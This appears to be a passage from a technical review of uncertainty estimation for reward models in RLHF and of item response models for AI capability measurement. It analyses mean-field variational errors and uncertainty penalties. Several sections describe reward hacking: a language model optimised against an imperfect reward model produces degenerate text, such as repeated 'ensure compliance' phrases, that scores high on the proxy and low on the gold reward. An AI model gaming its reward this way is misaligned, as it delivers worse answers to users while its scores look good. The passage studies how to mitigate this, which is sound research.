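*Approximated Variational Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024) applies AVRIL's approach to language models. It points out a further difficulty, which is that the reward keeps changing while the network is still learning Q-values for it. Any version of this approach that keeps a single set of Q-values could also have AVRIL's variance problem, even if its reward distribution includes correlations.

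### A posterior over Q-values with correlations

QVIRL puts its approximate posterior on the Q-values and derives the rewards from them. For each state-action pair, a network outputs a mean, a standard deviation and a position in an abstract space. Pairs that are close in this space get highly correlated Q-values. The posterior is a joint Gaussian with explicit covariances.

Bajgar and colleagues include the covariances for two reasons. Adding a constant to every Q-value in a state does not change the likelihood of the expert's actions there, so the data leave the overall level uncertain. The formula that links rewards to Q-values also ties each Q-value to those of the states that follow. With a single possible next state s′ whose largest Q-value is V(s′), the variance of the reward is

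Var R(s, a) = Var Q(s, a) − 2γ Cov(Q(s, a), V(s′)) + γ² Var V(s′)

Suppose Q(s, a) and V(s′) each have a variance of 1, their correlation is 0.9, and γ is 0.9. The reward then has a variance of 0.19. A mean-field fit would shrink both variances to 0.19 and drop the covariance, which gives the reward a variance of 0.34. It would understate the variance of the Q-values by a factor of five but overstate that of the reward. The direction of the error in a reward's variance therefore depends on whether the method factorises over rewards or over the Q-values that determine them.

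V(s′) is the maximum of several correlated Gaussians, so it is not itself Gaussian. QVIRL approximates it with a Gaussian by combining the actions two at a time and matching the mean and variance at each step. Judging by the coverage figures, this does little harm to the estimates for individual rewards, but the tails are less accurate. When plans were made for the worst 10% of cases and then scored under ValueWalk's posterior, those based on QVIRL scored 49.7 and those based on ValueWalk scored 62.1. A random policy scores about −17.

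AVRIL's posterior was also a poor guide for choosing which demonstration to request next. Over 30 requests, QVIRL nearly matched ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about 10.

The researchers also tested QVIRL on a lunar landing simulator, a driving simulator and two Atari games, but there they compared only returns and the likelihood of held-out expert actions. In these larger settings the developer must also choose a weight for the KL term, which the gridworld version does not need. QVIRL's good coverage was therefore shown only in gridworlds with known rules.

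### Four uncertainty methods for language-model reward models

*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four methods for estimating uncertainty in a language-model reward model's scores, none of them explicitly mean-field. An ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model uses the standard deviation of the members' scores. An ensemble of LoRA adapters does the same but also fine-tunes the language model. A dropout method makes repeated passes through a language model fine-tuned directly on preferences, and calculates the reward from how much the fine-tuning changed the answer's probability. A Bayesian linear head puts a Gaussian prior on the weights of a final linear layer and uses the Laplace approximation for their posterior.

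The researchers tuned each method on UltraFeedback, a set of about 62,000 comparisons, and tested the results on the RewardBench benchmark. They repeated the training on sets of 77,000 and 273,000 comparisons. The base models were general Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with 0.6 to 8 billion, already trained on 26 million comparisons. The LoRA ensemble and the dropout method need more computation, so the researchers ran them only on models with up to 4 billion parameters.

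No method consistently scored best on a metric that rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. The Bayesian linear head scored best in most settings but scored below the ensemble of small networks on UltraFeedback. The size of the base model and its earlier training mattered more than the uncertainty method.

All four had an ECE below 0.1, or 10 percentage points, in tests on two Qwen3 models. These low values are partly due to selection, because the researchers had first looked for settings with an ECE of at most 0.05 on validation data. As with the language-model adapters, a low ECE reveals little about the variance.

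*RewardUQ* also reports an error below 0.01 for the uncertainty bounds. Each method turns its reward r and uncertainty u into an interval from r − βu to r + βu, where β is an adjustable multiplier. The intervals for two answers give an upper and a lower limit on the probability that people prefer the first. The bound error measures how far the observed share of preferences in each bin falls outside these limits.

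This measure can't detect limits that are too wide, and it can miss limits that are too narrow. Because the test includes every comparison in both orders, limits of zero width have a bound error of half the ECE, which is zero if the predicted probabilities are perfectly calibrated. An error below 0.01 is therefore compatible with uncertainty that is much too small.

In the Bayesian linear head, the uncertainty is too small for a reason that follows from its formula. The Laplace approximation's precision matrix should be

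H = sum over comparisons of P(1 − P) (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + prior precision

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the language model's internal features for the chosen and rejected answers, and P is the predicted probability of the choice. The researchers followed earlier work and left out P(1 − P), because this weight changes whenever new data change the predictions, and recomputing the sum each time is expensive.

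The missing weight is at most 0.25, so leaving it out makes the variance at least four times too small in any direction that the data determine much better than the prior does. Where P is typically 0.9, the variance is about 11 times too small. The multiplier β can correct a uniform error but not one that differs between directions. The posterior of the linear head is thus too narrow even though it includes all the correlations between the head's weights. It also leaves out uncertainty about the features.

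### How far dropout is variational

Dropout is the closest of the four methods to variational inference. Gal and Ghahramani argued in 2016 that training with dropout approximately maximises an ELBO. Their distribution q switches each network unit on or off independently, so it factorises over units.

The dropout posterior still differs greatly from a mean-field Gaussian. All the weights that leave a unit switch on and off together, so they are perfectly correlated. The developer also usually sets the dropout rate p in advance, so the method does not fit a variance to the data. With the standard rescaling, a weight with mean m has a standard deviation of |m| √(p / (1 − p)). At a rate of 0.1, this is a third of |m|, whether the model was trained on a hundred comparisons or a million.

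Because of these differences, the formula for mean-field Gaussian variances does not apply to dropout, and dropout results are not evidence about mean-field Gaussians. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) cites two earlier studies that found that dropout approximates the posterior poorly.

### Preferences fix only differences

Since Bradley-Terry probabilities depend only on differences between rewards, the data determine the rewards only up to an added constant. If people only compare answers to the same prompt, each prompt can have its own constant. *RewardUQ* warns that this can inflate an ensemble's standard deviations, and that developers often overlook this problem.

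Suppose five ensemble members all score answer A one point higher than answer B, but their scores for B are 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8. Every member gives A the same 73% chance of winning, yet the standard deviation of each answer's score is 3.2. With β = 1, the method described above would therefore give a range of 0.5% to 99.9% for A's chance of winning.

*RewardUQ* fixes the additive constant in the reward by penalising the square of r⁺ + r⁻, the sum of the rewards for the two answers in a training pair. This penalty pulls each pair's average reward towards zero. The remaining uncertainty about the reward level depends on the penalty's strength, which the developer chooses.

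A mean-field approximation can also look much worse than it is when the rewards' additive constant is not fixed. Suppose the rewards of two answers have a Gaussian posterior in which each has a variance of 50.25 and their correlation is 0.99. Almost all of this variance comes from the unknown constant, and the difference between the rewards has a variance of only 1.0. A mean-field fit gives each reward a variance of 1.0, about 50 times too small, and the difference a variance of 2.0, twice the true value. The fit therefore looks severely overconfident if only the individual variances are checked, although it is underconfident about the difference, which is all that the comparisons inform.

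When a developer chooses between answers to the same prompt, the relevant variance is that of the difference between the answers' scores. The variance of a single score matters when the developer subtracts an uncertainty penalty from it, which requires first fixing the additive constant in the reward scores.

### A Gaussian over 200 directions

Zhou and Biyik developed PreferenceEKF to learn from few comparisons in robotics, where each one takes a person's time. They train a reward network on a small warm-up set and extract the 200 main directions in which its weights moved. They then keep a full-covariance Gaussian over positions along those directions and update it after every comparison with an extended Kalman filter, a standard algorithm for tracking a changing quantity from noisy measurements.

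This posterior includes correlations, but it allows uncertainty only along the 200 directions, while the networks have more than 4,000 weights. Harvey and colleagues found that a similar restriction to a few directions understated predictive variance in regression. The filter also treats each yes-or-no answer as a number with Gaussian noise. The developer sets the variance of that noise in advance, which affects the width of the posterior.

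Across 12 simulated tasks with 60 comparisons each, PreferenceEKF predicted held-out preferences at least as well as each of four baselines: a five-member ensemble, dropout, a Laplace approximation and MCMC over the last layer's weights. It ran about five times faster than the ensemble and more than 40 times faster than MCMC.

Zhou and Biyik tested calibration on one of these tasks with three random seeds. PreferenceEKF had the lowest ECE and the second-best Brier score (the average squared error of the predicted probabilities), behind an ensemble that chose its own questions. Zhou and Biyik could have used the last-layer MCMC as a reference posterior for that layer, but they included it only as another competing method. The scores again concern predicted preferences.

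### Variational reward models for language models

Two reward models from 2026 do use variational inference, though neither puts a distribution on the language model's weights. Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, write the reward of an answer as a sum of products:

r = θ₁Φ₁ + θ₂Φ₂ + … + θ_KΦ_K

The factors θ describe one answer, and the weights Φ are the same for all answers. Both are non-negative, with priors that favour values near zero. The approximate posterior is q(θ | prompt, answer) × q(Φ), built from Weibull distributions, a two-parameter family on the positive numbers. A language model computes the parameters of q(θ | prompt, answer) from the text. This model is the closest to mean-field inference among the preference-trained models here.

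The Gaussian theory doesn't carry over exactly, but it suggests the direction of the errors. Doubling Φ₁ and halving θ₁ for every answer leaves all the rewards unchanged, so the data should make the two negatively correlated in the posterior. A q that treats them as independent would then understate the uncertainty of each and could overstate that of their product. Han and Yang's result on latent variables also implies too little variance for Φ, because q treats each answer's factors as independent of the shared weights.

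The width of q also depends on η, a weight that Duan and colleagues put on the KL terms. Dividing their objective by η turns it into an ordinary ELBO in which every comparison counts 1/η times. An η below 1 therefore makes the posterior narrower than the data justify.

The main experiments test accuracy, resistance to wrong labels, bias towards long answers and the results of training a language model against the reward. With 40,000 training comparisons, the method raised a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from 68.8% to 74.2%. On a test designed to expose length bias, it cut the correlation between an answer's length and its reward from 0.488 to 0.123. Sparse factors might produce these useful gains even if the variance of q were wrong.

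*Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) presents a reward model that adapts to the preferences shown by example comparisons in its prompt. For each new pair of answers, it outputs a Beta distribution over the probability that the first answer beats the second. Because this posterior covers only one number, mean-field shrinkage can't affect it.

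Its spread has another source. The training loss multiplies the KL term by λ/N, where N is the number of examples in the prompt. Hong and colleagues derive the Beta distribution that minimises the loss for a single pair. With a uniform prior, its mean μ and concentration τ (higher means narrower) are

μ = (1 + N/λ) / (2 + N/λ)

τ = 2 + N/λ

With λ = 1 and one example, the distribution has a mean of 0.67 and a standard deviation of 0.24. This is the exact posterior after one judge has preferred the first answer. With 16 examples, the mean is 0.94 and the standard deviation is 0.05, as if 16 judges had all preferred the first answer. But the examples can come from other prompts, so how much they count as evidence about this pair is a modelling choice. A trained network won't reach the optimum for every pair, because all pairs share its parameters, but λ and N still determine the spread at the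 optimum.

Hong and colleagues tested calibration on comparisons about moral dilemmas. They reversed a share of the examples in the prompt and measured whether the model's choices shifted in proportion. The model had a lower calibration error than a language model acting as a judge. The test evaluates the mean of the Beta distribution but not its concentration.

### Measured overconfidence and inferred overconfidence

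The formula 1/(Σ⁻¹)ᵢᵢ gives the variances of a factorised Gaussian fitted to a Gaussian posterior by minimising the reverse KL. None of the methods in this table meets all of these conditions.

| Method | Quantity with a distribution | Correlations | Evidence about the spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVRIL | reward of each state | none | coverage and MCMC comparison in gridworlds |
| QVIRL | Q-values, which determine the rewards | included | coverage and MCMC comparison in gridworlds |
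| Ensembles | none (separately trained models) | not applicable | calibration of predicted preferences |
| Dropout | on/off switches for units | only between weights of the same unit | calibration of predicted preferences |
| Bayesian linear head | weights of the last layer | included | calibration of predicted preferences |
| PreferenceEKF | position along 200 directions in weight space | included | calibration of predicted preferences, on one task |
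| Non-negative reward model | factors of each answer and shared weights | none | no direct test in the main experiments |
| In-context reward model | preference probability for one pair | not applicable | calibration of the mean |

AVRIL's overconfidence has been measured. The unweighted linear head's posterior is too narrow, which follows from its formula, but nobody appears to have measured the effect on coverage. For the non-negative reward model, understated variance is inferred from theory about simpler posteriors. There is no such evidence for a mean-field Gaussian over the weights of a language-model reward model, because none of these researchers fitted one.

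Directly measuring the error in mean-field variances looks feasible for the last layer of a reward model. With fixed features, fitting a linear reward head is a logistic regression, with about a thousand weights for the smallest Qwen3 model. The log posterior is concave, so a long MCMC run could provide reference variances to check the mean-field fit against, both for single weights and for differences between rewards. Bayesian REX, a method for learning rewards from ranked demonstrations, already samples last-layer reward weights by MCMC.

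## What an understated reward variance does when a system is optimised against it

Developers use a reward model in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model generates n answers to a prompt, and developers keep the one the reward model scores highest. In reinforcement learning, they train the language model itself, called the policy, to produce high-scoring answers. Both methods search for high scores, and an answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. A harder search finds more of these errors. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. This is called over-optimisation or reward hacking.

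*Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example. When asked to name a company that gives back to its community, an over-trained model produced a long string of phrases such as "ensure compliance" and "ensure quality". The reward model scored this answer at 7.1, while the gold model, a larger reward model that stood in for human judgement, scored it at −0.9.

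In reinforcement learning, the policy usually maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the model it started from, which limits how far it moves from that model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(reward/β) and rescales. If an answer's reward is 1 too high, its probability relative to a correctly scored answer is therefore about 7 times too high at β = 0.5 and about 22,000 times too high at β = 0.1. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) derives an exact formula for the true reward lost by optimising an imperfect reward model, and the formula depends on the reward model's error through the same exponential.

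The main defence is to subtract a penalty that grows with the reward model's uncertainty. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the simplest case for it. If two answers have almost equal estimated rewards but one estimate is much more uncertain, the answer with the more certain estimate is the better choice. A policy that only maximises estimated reward will still pick whichever estimate is slightly higher. The penalty is calculated from the variance, so a posterior that understates the variance makes the penalty too small.

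### Optimistic and pessimistic rewards

Hahami and colleagues derive two candidates for the single number that should replace the score when an answer's reward has a distribution p with mean μ and variance σ².

For the optimistic one, they shift the rewards so that none exceeds zero and treat exp(r/β) as the probability that an answer with reward r is a success. They average this probability over p and match the result to the formula for the best policy:

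optimistic reward = β log(average of exp(r/β))

The exponential gives high rewards more weight than low ones, so uncertainty raises the result. For a Gaussian it equals μ + σ²/(2β).

For the pessimistic one, they imagine an adversary who can replace p with any distribution Q at a cost of β KL(Q||p), and who wants the average reward plus this cost to be as low as possible. The adversary's best choice is p reweighted by exp(−r/β). If p is Gaussian, this keeps the variance and lowers the mean by σ²/β, at a cost of σ²/(2β), so

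pessimistic reward = μ − σ²/β + σ²/(2β) = μ − σ²/(2β)

Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the policy and the adversary for simplicity, and note that the two could differ. Their formula covers three rules that Coste and colleagues proposed earlier for ensembles. A very large β gives the mean score, and a β close to zero gives the lowest score from any ensemble member. If the reward is Gaussian, the formula gives the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ = 1/(2β).

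Understating the variance moves both rewards towards μ. If the fitted variance is a fraction c of the true one, the optimistic reward is too low by (1 − c)σ²/(2β). This error is in the safe direction, because it gives the policy less encouragement to produce uncertain answers. The pessimistic reward is too high by the same amount, which makes the answer too likely by a factor of exp((1 − c)σ²/(2β²)) compared with an answer whose variance is correct. With a true variance of 1 and c = 0.19, the mean-field figure for two parameters with a correlation of 0.9, the factor is 5 at β = 0.5 and about 25,000 at β = 0.2.

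When the model is correct and the posterior is exact, choosing the answer with the highest posterior mean maximises expected reward, so a pessimistic penalty for uncertainty is not needed for that goal. The reasons to add one are doubt about the model or a wish to avoid bad outcomes even if that lowers the average reward.

### Two features that rose and fell together

A linear reward head with two features is enough to show how a mean-field penalty can fail. Let one feature be the amount of correct detail in an answer and the other its length. In the training comparisons, longer answers also had more correct detail, so the data determine what the two features are worth together but not how that value divides between them. Let the posterior precision matrix of the two weights be

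[[13, 12], [12, 13]]

This matrix results from a prior variance of 1 on each weight and 48 evenly matched comparisons in which one answer scores one unit higher than the other on both features.

Suppose two new answers are each at distance 1 from a reference answer in feature space. The ordinary answer is longer and more detailed than the reference, while the padded answer is longer but less detailed. The exact variance of the reward, relative to the reference answer, is 0.04 for the ordinary answer and 1 for the padded one. The mean-field fit gives each weight a variance of 1/13, or 0.077, and because it has no correlations, it gives the same variance to every answer at distance 1. The ratios of mean-field to exact variance are 1.92 and 0.08, which average 1, as they must.

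Suppose the reward model estimates the padded answer's reward at 1.5 and the ordinary answer's at 1.0, and the developer subtracts one standard deviation.

| Answer | Estimated reward | Exact penalty | Mean-field penalty | Score with exact penalty | Score with mean-field penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Padded | 1.5 | 1.00 | 0.28 | 0.50 | 1.22 |

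The exact penalty puts the ordinary answer ahead of the padded one, but the mean-field penalty leaves the padded answer ahead, as it would be with no penalty.

The padded answer's high estimated reward could come from a prior centred on an older reward model's weights, or from a few comparisons in which judges wrongly preferred padding. If the prior were centred on zero and the two features had never varied separately in training, the estimated reward for padding would be zero and optimisation would not favour it.

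Rescaling the variances does not help. Multiplying the mean-field penalty by 3.6 gives the padded answer its correct penalty of 1, but it also gives the ordinary answer a penalty of 1, when the correct value is 0.2. The padded answer still wins, by 0.5 to 0. Multiplying every variance by the same constant cannot change which of two answers counts as more uncertain, and the mean-field fit can make unequal uncertainties look equal or reverse their order. For example, an ordinary answer at distance 1.2 from the reference would get a mean-field penalty of 0.33, more than the padded answer's 0.28, although its exact penalty is 0.24 and the padded answer's is 1.

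The same thing happens in reinforcement learning. The exact pessimistic reward divides the odds of the padded answer against the ordinary one by 6.8 at β = 0.5 and by about 160,000 at β = 0.2. The mean-field version leaves the odds unchanged at both settings. If the policy can move any distance in feature space and the penalty is a multiple of the variance, the best distance in each of the two directions is proportional to the ratio of the estimated reward per unit to the variance. A policy trained with the mean-field penalty would therefore go 13 times too far towards padding and only about half as far as it should towards longer answers with more detail.

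Testing on held-out comparisons like the training data would not reveal the problem, because the two features rise together in those too. The low calibration errors in *RewardUQ* were also measured on benchmark comparisons, not on answers found by an optimiser.

### Where this reasoning weakens

Mean-field variances stay close to the prior's when there are many parameters and little variety in the data, as in the regressions with 1,024 parameters. If the head had 1,000 features instead of two, all rising and falling together, and the data held the same total information about their shared direction, a padded answer would get almost exactly the right penalty. But an ordinary answer would lose 0.99 instead of 0.20, so the penalty still could not distinguish padded answers from ordinary ones. A developer who found the resulting policy too cautious might reduce the multiplier, which would make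 the penalty on padded answers too small again.

A posterior over the last layer that includes all the correlations avoids the problem, since it gives the correct variances of 0.04 for the ordinary answer and 1 for the padded one. Even an incorrect posterior can avoid it. The Bayesian linear head in *RewardUQ* omits the weight P(1 − P) on each comparison. In the two-feature example, this shrinks the ordinary answer's variance to about 0.01 but leaves the padded answer's at 1, because only the prior constrains that direction. Understating variance does much less harm where data are plentiful than where they are scarce. A last-layer posterior still omits uncertainty about the features.

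Developers also tend to tune the penalty by hand. If every variance is too small by the same factor, a larger λ fully corrects the error, but this does not help with the padded answer. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned λ "may be absorbing miscalibration" and warn that calibration becomes essential once λ is fixed at 1/(2β).

The other parts of a penalty are also imprecise. With five ensemble members, the estimated variance has a typical relative error of about 71%, even if the members are perfect independent draws. The Gaussian formula can also penalise too heavily. Hahami and colleagues give the example of a ten-member ensemble in which eight members score a suspect answer highly and two score it low. At small values of β, the formula gives the answer a reward below every member's score. In a real system, these errors could hide a mean-field error or partly cancel it.

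### Evidence that penalties help

Yang and colleagues tested the idea in 2024 on models that are small by present standards. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters to choose between the answers in each pair, and trained a reward model with 70 million parameters on those choices. They then fitted a Laplace approximation to the reward model's LoRA weights, which gave each answer's reward a Gaussian distribution. For best-of-n sampling, they generated 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts with a language model.

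Without a penalty, the gold score of the selected answer rose with n and then fell. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation or the variance gave considerably better gold scores at large n, and the two penalties did about equally well. An ensemble of reward models also beat a single unpenalised one, and adding the Laplace penalty, which came from a posterior that was not mean-field, improved the ensemble further.

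The combined method also makes an independence assumption. Yang and colleagues calculate the variance of the ensemble's average score by adding up the members' variances and dividing by the square of the number of members. This is correct only if the members' errors are independent, but all the members learned from the same comparisons. With five members of equal variance whose errors have a correlation of 0.5, the true variance would be three times the assumed one. Yang and colleagues tried a range of multipliers, which could make up for a uniform shortfall of this kind.

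Eisenstein and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles reduce reward hacking but do not eliminate it, because all the members can be wrong about the same answers. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove a result that explains this, though their paper includes no experiments on reward hacking. As the number of members n grows, a policy optimised against the members' average score approaches the performance of one optimised against the expected score, with a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. If the expected score equals the true reward, over-optimisation disappears in the limit. If it is biased, for example because every member started from the same base model, the policy ends up optimised for the biased score. A variance penalty would not catch the answers that all the members get wrong, because the members agree about them. An exact posterior would not catch them either if the bias comes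 from the judges.

Recent work supports penalising uncertainty but mostly measures it without a posterior. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network's error is larger on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward model's score. They tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths questions, using answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With the reward model alone, accuracy peaked at 79.3% but fell to 71.5% when selecting from 512 answers. The penalty raised accuracy at 512 answers to 81.1%.

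Yu and colleagues also replaced the reward model's features with those of a random network, which gives a poorer signal of uncertainty. They tried five weights on each signal. At 512 answers, the poorer signal reached at most 74.9%, while the better one reached 81.0%. This is the closest experimental parallel to the two-feature example, because none of the five weights made up for a signal that ranked answers badly, although neither signal is a posterior variance.

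Their results on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks, are less encouraging. The network had been trained only on GSM8K answers. With 512 answers to choose from, accuracy was 1.7% with the reward model alone and 11.0% with the penalty, but 22.1% when the researchers ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. A penalty can evidently help and still be too weak to correct for a reward model that is badly wrong.

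*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a penalty that depends on direction. It assumes that the reward model's errors are bounded on typical answers from the model before reinforcement learning. The worst possible error on an answer with features h is then proportional to √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h), where Σ is the covariance of the typical answers' features. This error is large in directions where typical answers vary little, such as more length with less detail. A developer who kept only the diagonal of Σ to save computation would lose that information. In the two-feature example, where both features vary equally, the penalty would again be the same in every direction.

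*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) reports a 93.6% reduction in visits to a gridworld trap that has a high visible reward but a low true one. The method discounts rewards when the Q-value estimates in an ensemble or the simulated human judges disagree. An ablation on another gridworld task supports the use of penalties more generally. Estimating both sources of uncertainty without discounting reduced trap visits only from 16.2 to 13.5, while discounting on the ensemble's disagreement alone reduced them to 4. The 93.6% figure is weaker evidence about real reward models, because Singha designed one of the three simulated judges to score the traps erratically.

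Of these studies of over-optimisation, only Duan and colleagues' uses a factorised variational posterior. They used their non-negative reward model to train two 8-billion-parameter Llama models by reinforcement learning. For one of these, GPT-4.1 preferred the trained model's answers in 50% of comparisons and the starting model's in 22%, with ties in the rest. Two human experts who judged 50 pairs gave similar results, preferring the trained model's answers in 51% on average and the starting model's in 31%.

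The benchmark results are more mixed. The paper reports average gains over the starting models of 12.2 and 6.6 percentage points across eight benchmarks, but the individual scores it lists give average gains of only 7.5 and 0.2. About two thirds of the larger gain comes from one trivia benchmark, TriviaQA. In best-of-n sampling, an ordinary reward model's choices got worse under strong selection, while those of the non-negative model remained consistent with a gold model.

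These gains are weak evidence about mean-field variance, because the sparse factors could explain them and the method does not subtract a variance penalty. Duan and colleagues also set the weight on the KL terms to 10⁻⁵ because it gave the best average accuracy, not to make the posterior's width represent uncertainty. The harm in the two-feature example is therefore a derived result, since none of these experiments measured what happens when developers subtract a mean-field variance from a language-model reward.

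### Choosing which comparisons to collect

Developers can also use the posterior to decide which comparisons to ask people about, which is called active learning. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) builds on a standard rule that picks the question with the largest expected information gain about the parameters. A question scores highly if plausible parameter values predict different answers to it.

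In the two-feature example, the best question asks a judge to compare two answers that differ in the padding direction. If the judge seems equally likely to choose either answer, the expected information gain under the exact posterior is 0.094 nats, compared with 0.005 nats for a question in which both features rise together. Under the mean-field posterior, the gain is 0.009 nats for both questions. There is then no reason to prefer the first question, which would show whether length is worth anything without detail, so the gap in the data that makes padding exploitable can persist.

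Better-chosen questions do not always produce a better reward model, though. In Zhou and Biyik's robotics tasks, PreferenceEKF predicted preferences no better with actively chosen questions than with random ones, even though its active version outperformed the active versions of every rival method except last-layer MCMC, which it matched. On tasks like these, using a mean-field posterior to choose questions might do little harm even if the choices were no better than random. The harm should be greater when random questions rarely separate the features that an optimiser can exploit.

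## Capability measurement: abilities estimated from benchmark answers

An item response model starts from a table with one row for each AI model and one column for each test question, or "item". Each cell holds 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one. The analyst uses the table to estimate an ability θ for every model and a difficulty d for every item, all on one scale. In the Rasch model, the chance of a right answer is σ(θ − d). If the difficulties are known, the most likely ability is the one at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. For example, a model that gets two right out of three items with difficulties −1, 0 and 1 has an estimated ability of 0.80. At that ability, its chances on the three items are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.

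Nobody knows the difficulties in advance, so they have to be estimated from the same table, by applying the same rule to the columns. If all three items were really one unit harder, the same two right answers would imply an ability of 1.80. A mean-field fit leaves out this connection between difficulty and ability.

Under the Rasch model, two AI models with the same number of right answers on the same items always get the same ability. The two-parameter model multiplies θ − d by each item's discrimination, which controls how sharply the item separates strong models from weak ones. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, point out that two models with equal accuracy can then get different abilities because they miss different items. An ability is a parameter of the statistical model the evaluator chose, and its margin of error assumes that this choice was right.

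### How researchers put intervals on the abilities

The clearest mean-field case is RIDE, for which Li and colleagues fitted the Rasch model with the software package py-irt. They used the estimated difficulties to train a ranker, a small network that picks the harder of two questions. The ranker then rewarded a language model for rewriting questions into harder ones. Each question had only 35 answers, so its difficulty was quite uncertain. With a prior variance of 1 and answers that are as informative as possible, each difficulty has a posterior standard deviation of about 0.32, and two questions whose estimates differ by 0.5 have about an 87% chance of being in the right order. Li and colleagues trained the ranker as if the order of such pairs were certain, although they gave less weight to pairs with similar difficulties.

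Other work on AI models doesn't use a variational posterior. *The Masked Advantage* computes point estimates by maximum likelihood for roughly 80 models. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* computes standard errors both from a formula and by a bootstrap, which refits the model to 200 resampled versions of the data. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier models, resampled task families, tasks and attempts to put intervals on its 2025 estimates of how long a task AI agents can complete. HiBayES, a statistical package from the UK's AI Security Institute, fits its hierarchical models by MCMC. A mean-field approximation can't have narrowed any of these intervals, though they may be wrong for other reasons.

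Laplace-PSN-IRT is a less obvious case. It builds on PSN-IRT, a neural item response model that Zhou and colleagues published in 2026 with point estimates only, which they compared with those from MCMC and variational baselines. Mandujano Reyes added a Laplace approximation to the final layers. The posterior for the abilities holds every item parameter fixed at its best estimate, and the posterior for the difficulties holds every ability fixed, so each ignores uncertainty about the other parameters. Mean-field inference ignores the same uncertainty when the posterior is Gaussian, so these intervals are probably too narrow.

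The reported numbers suggest that the ability posteriors are too wide. The 12 abilities ranged from −7.4 to 6.8, and a quarter were at or below −1.6, so the top model led at least three others by more than 8 units. Only two pairs passed the 95% mark, so at least one of these leads must have fallen short. If the posterior is Gaussian, the standard deviation of that difference must be above 5. In a Rasch model, 20,000 answers per model, about two thirds of the question pool, would reduce the standard deviation of a difference to about 0.1, even if the average answer carried only a twenty-fifth of the maximum information. The four-parameter model in PSN-IRT complicates the comparison, but it seems unlikely to explain a factor of 50.

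The finding that so few pairs can be told apart is therefore weak evidence about the models, and may be due more to the approximation. Mandujano Reyes checked the ability posterior on held-out answers and found a calibration error of 0.05 to 0.07, but this is a weak test of a variance. A joint posterior over both final layers, which would have kept the connection between abilities and items, had a higher calibration error than the two separate posteriors.

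### Ten models and a hundred items

The Rasch model is simple enough that its mean-field error has a formula. Suppose M models all answer the same N items, and approximate the log posterior by a quadratic, which makes the posterior Gaussian. One answer contributes a curvature of P(1 − P), where P is the chance of getting it right. Call this w and take it to be the same for every answer. Its largest possible value is 1/4, when P is one half. With prior precisions τ_θ for the abilities and τ_d for the difficulties, the entries of the posterior precision matrix are

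each ability: Nw + τ_θ

each difficulty: Mw + τ_d

each ability paired with a difficulty: −w

and zero everywhere else. The mean-field variance of an ability is one over its diagonal entry, 1/(Nw + τ_θ), which is the variance it would have if all the difficulties were known. Inverting the whole matrix gives the true marginal variance:

exact variance = 1/(Nw + τ_θ) × [1 + w²N / (τ_θτ_d + τ_dNw + τ_θMw)]

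With 10 models, 100 items, a curvature of 1/4 and an ability prior precision of 1, the mean-field variance of each ability is 1/26, a standard deviation of 0.196. If the difficulty prior also has a precision of 1, the exact standard deviation is 0.217, and a nominal 95% mean-field interval contains about 92% of the exact posterior mass. That error would rarely matter. With a vaguer difficulty prior, of precision 0.1, the exact standard deviation is 0.293 and the interval contains about 81%. The mean-field standard deviation is 0.196 in both cases because it is calculated as if the difficulties were known, so the precision of their prior doesn't affect it.

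The table applies the formula to datasets of other dimensions, with the same curvature and ability prior. The 35 × 2,000 rows have the dimensions of RIDE's data but not necessarily its priors. The last row is typical of an exam taken by people.

| Test takers | Items | Difficulty prior precision | Mean-field standard deviation | Exact standard deviation | Posterior mass in nominal 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
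| 10 | 100 | 1 | 0.196 | 0.217 | 92% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.1 | 0.196 | 0.293 | 81% |
| 35 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.045 | 0.050 | 92% |
| 35 | 2,000 | 0.1 | 0.045 | 0.079 | 73% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.1 | 0.408 | 0.409 | 95% |

Adding items makes the estimates more precise, but it also makes mean-field understate their variance by a larger proportion. As N grows, the ratio of mean-field to exact variance falls towards τ_d/(τ_d + w), which is 0.80 for the tighter prior and 0.29 for the vaguer one. Adding test takers reduces the understatement, because the prior on a thousand abilities fixes the location of the scale. The understatement is largest at a curvature of 1/4. Answers that are nearly always right or nearly always wrong have a lower curvature, so the understatement is smaller for them.

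All of the missing variance is uncertainty about the overall level of the scale, which every ability shares, so it cancels when one ability is subtracted from another. The variance of the difference between two abilities is 2/26 under both the mean-field fit and the exact posterior, for both difficulty priors. For a set of equally correlated parameters on their own, the fit slightly overstated the variance of differences. It does not do so here because the posterior also includes the items, and the abilities are independent given the item difficulties.

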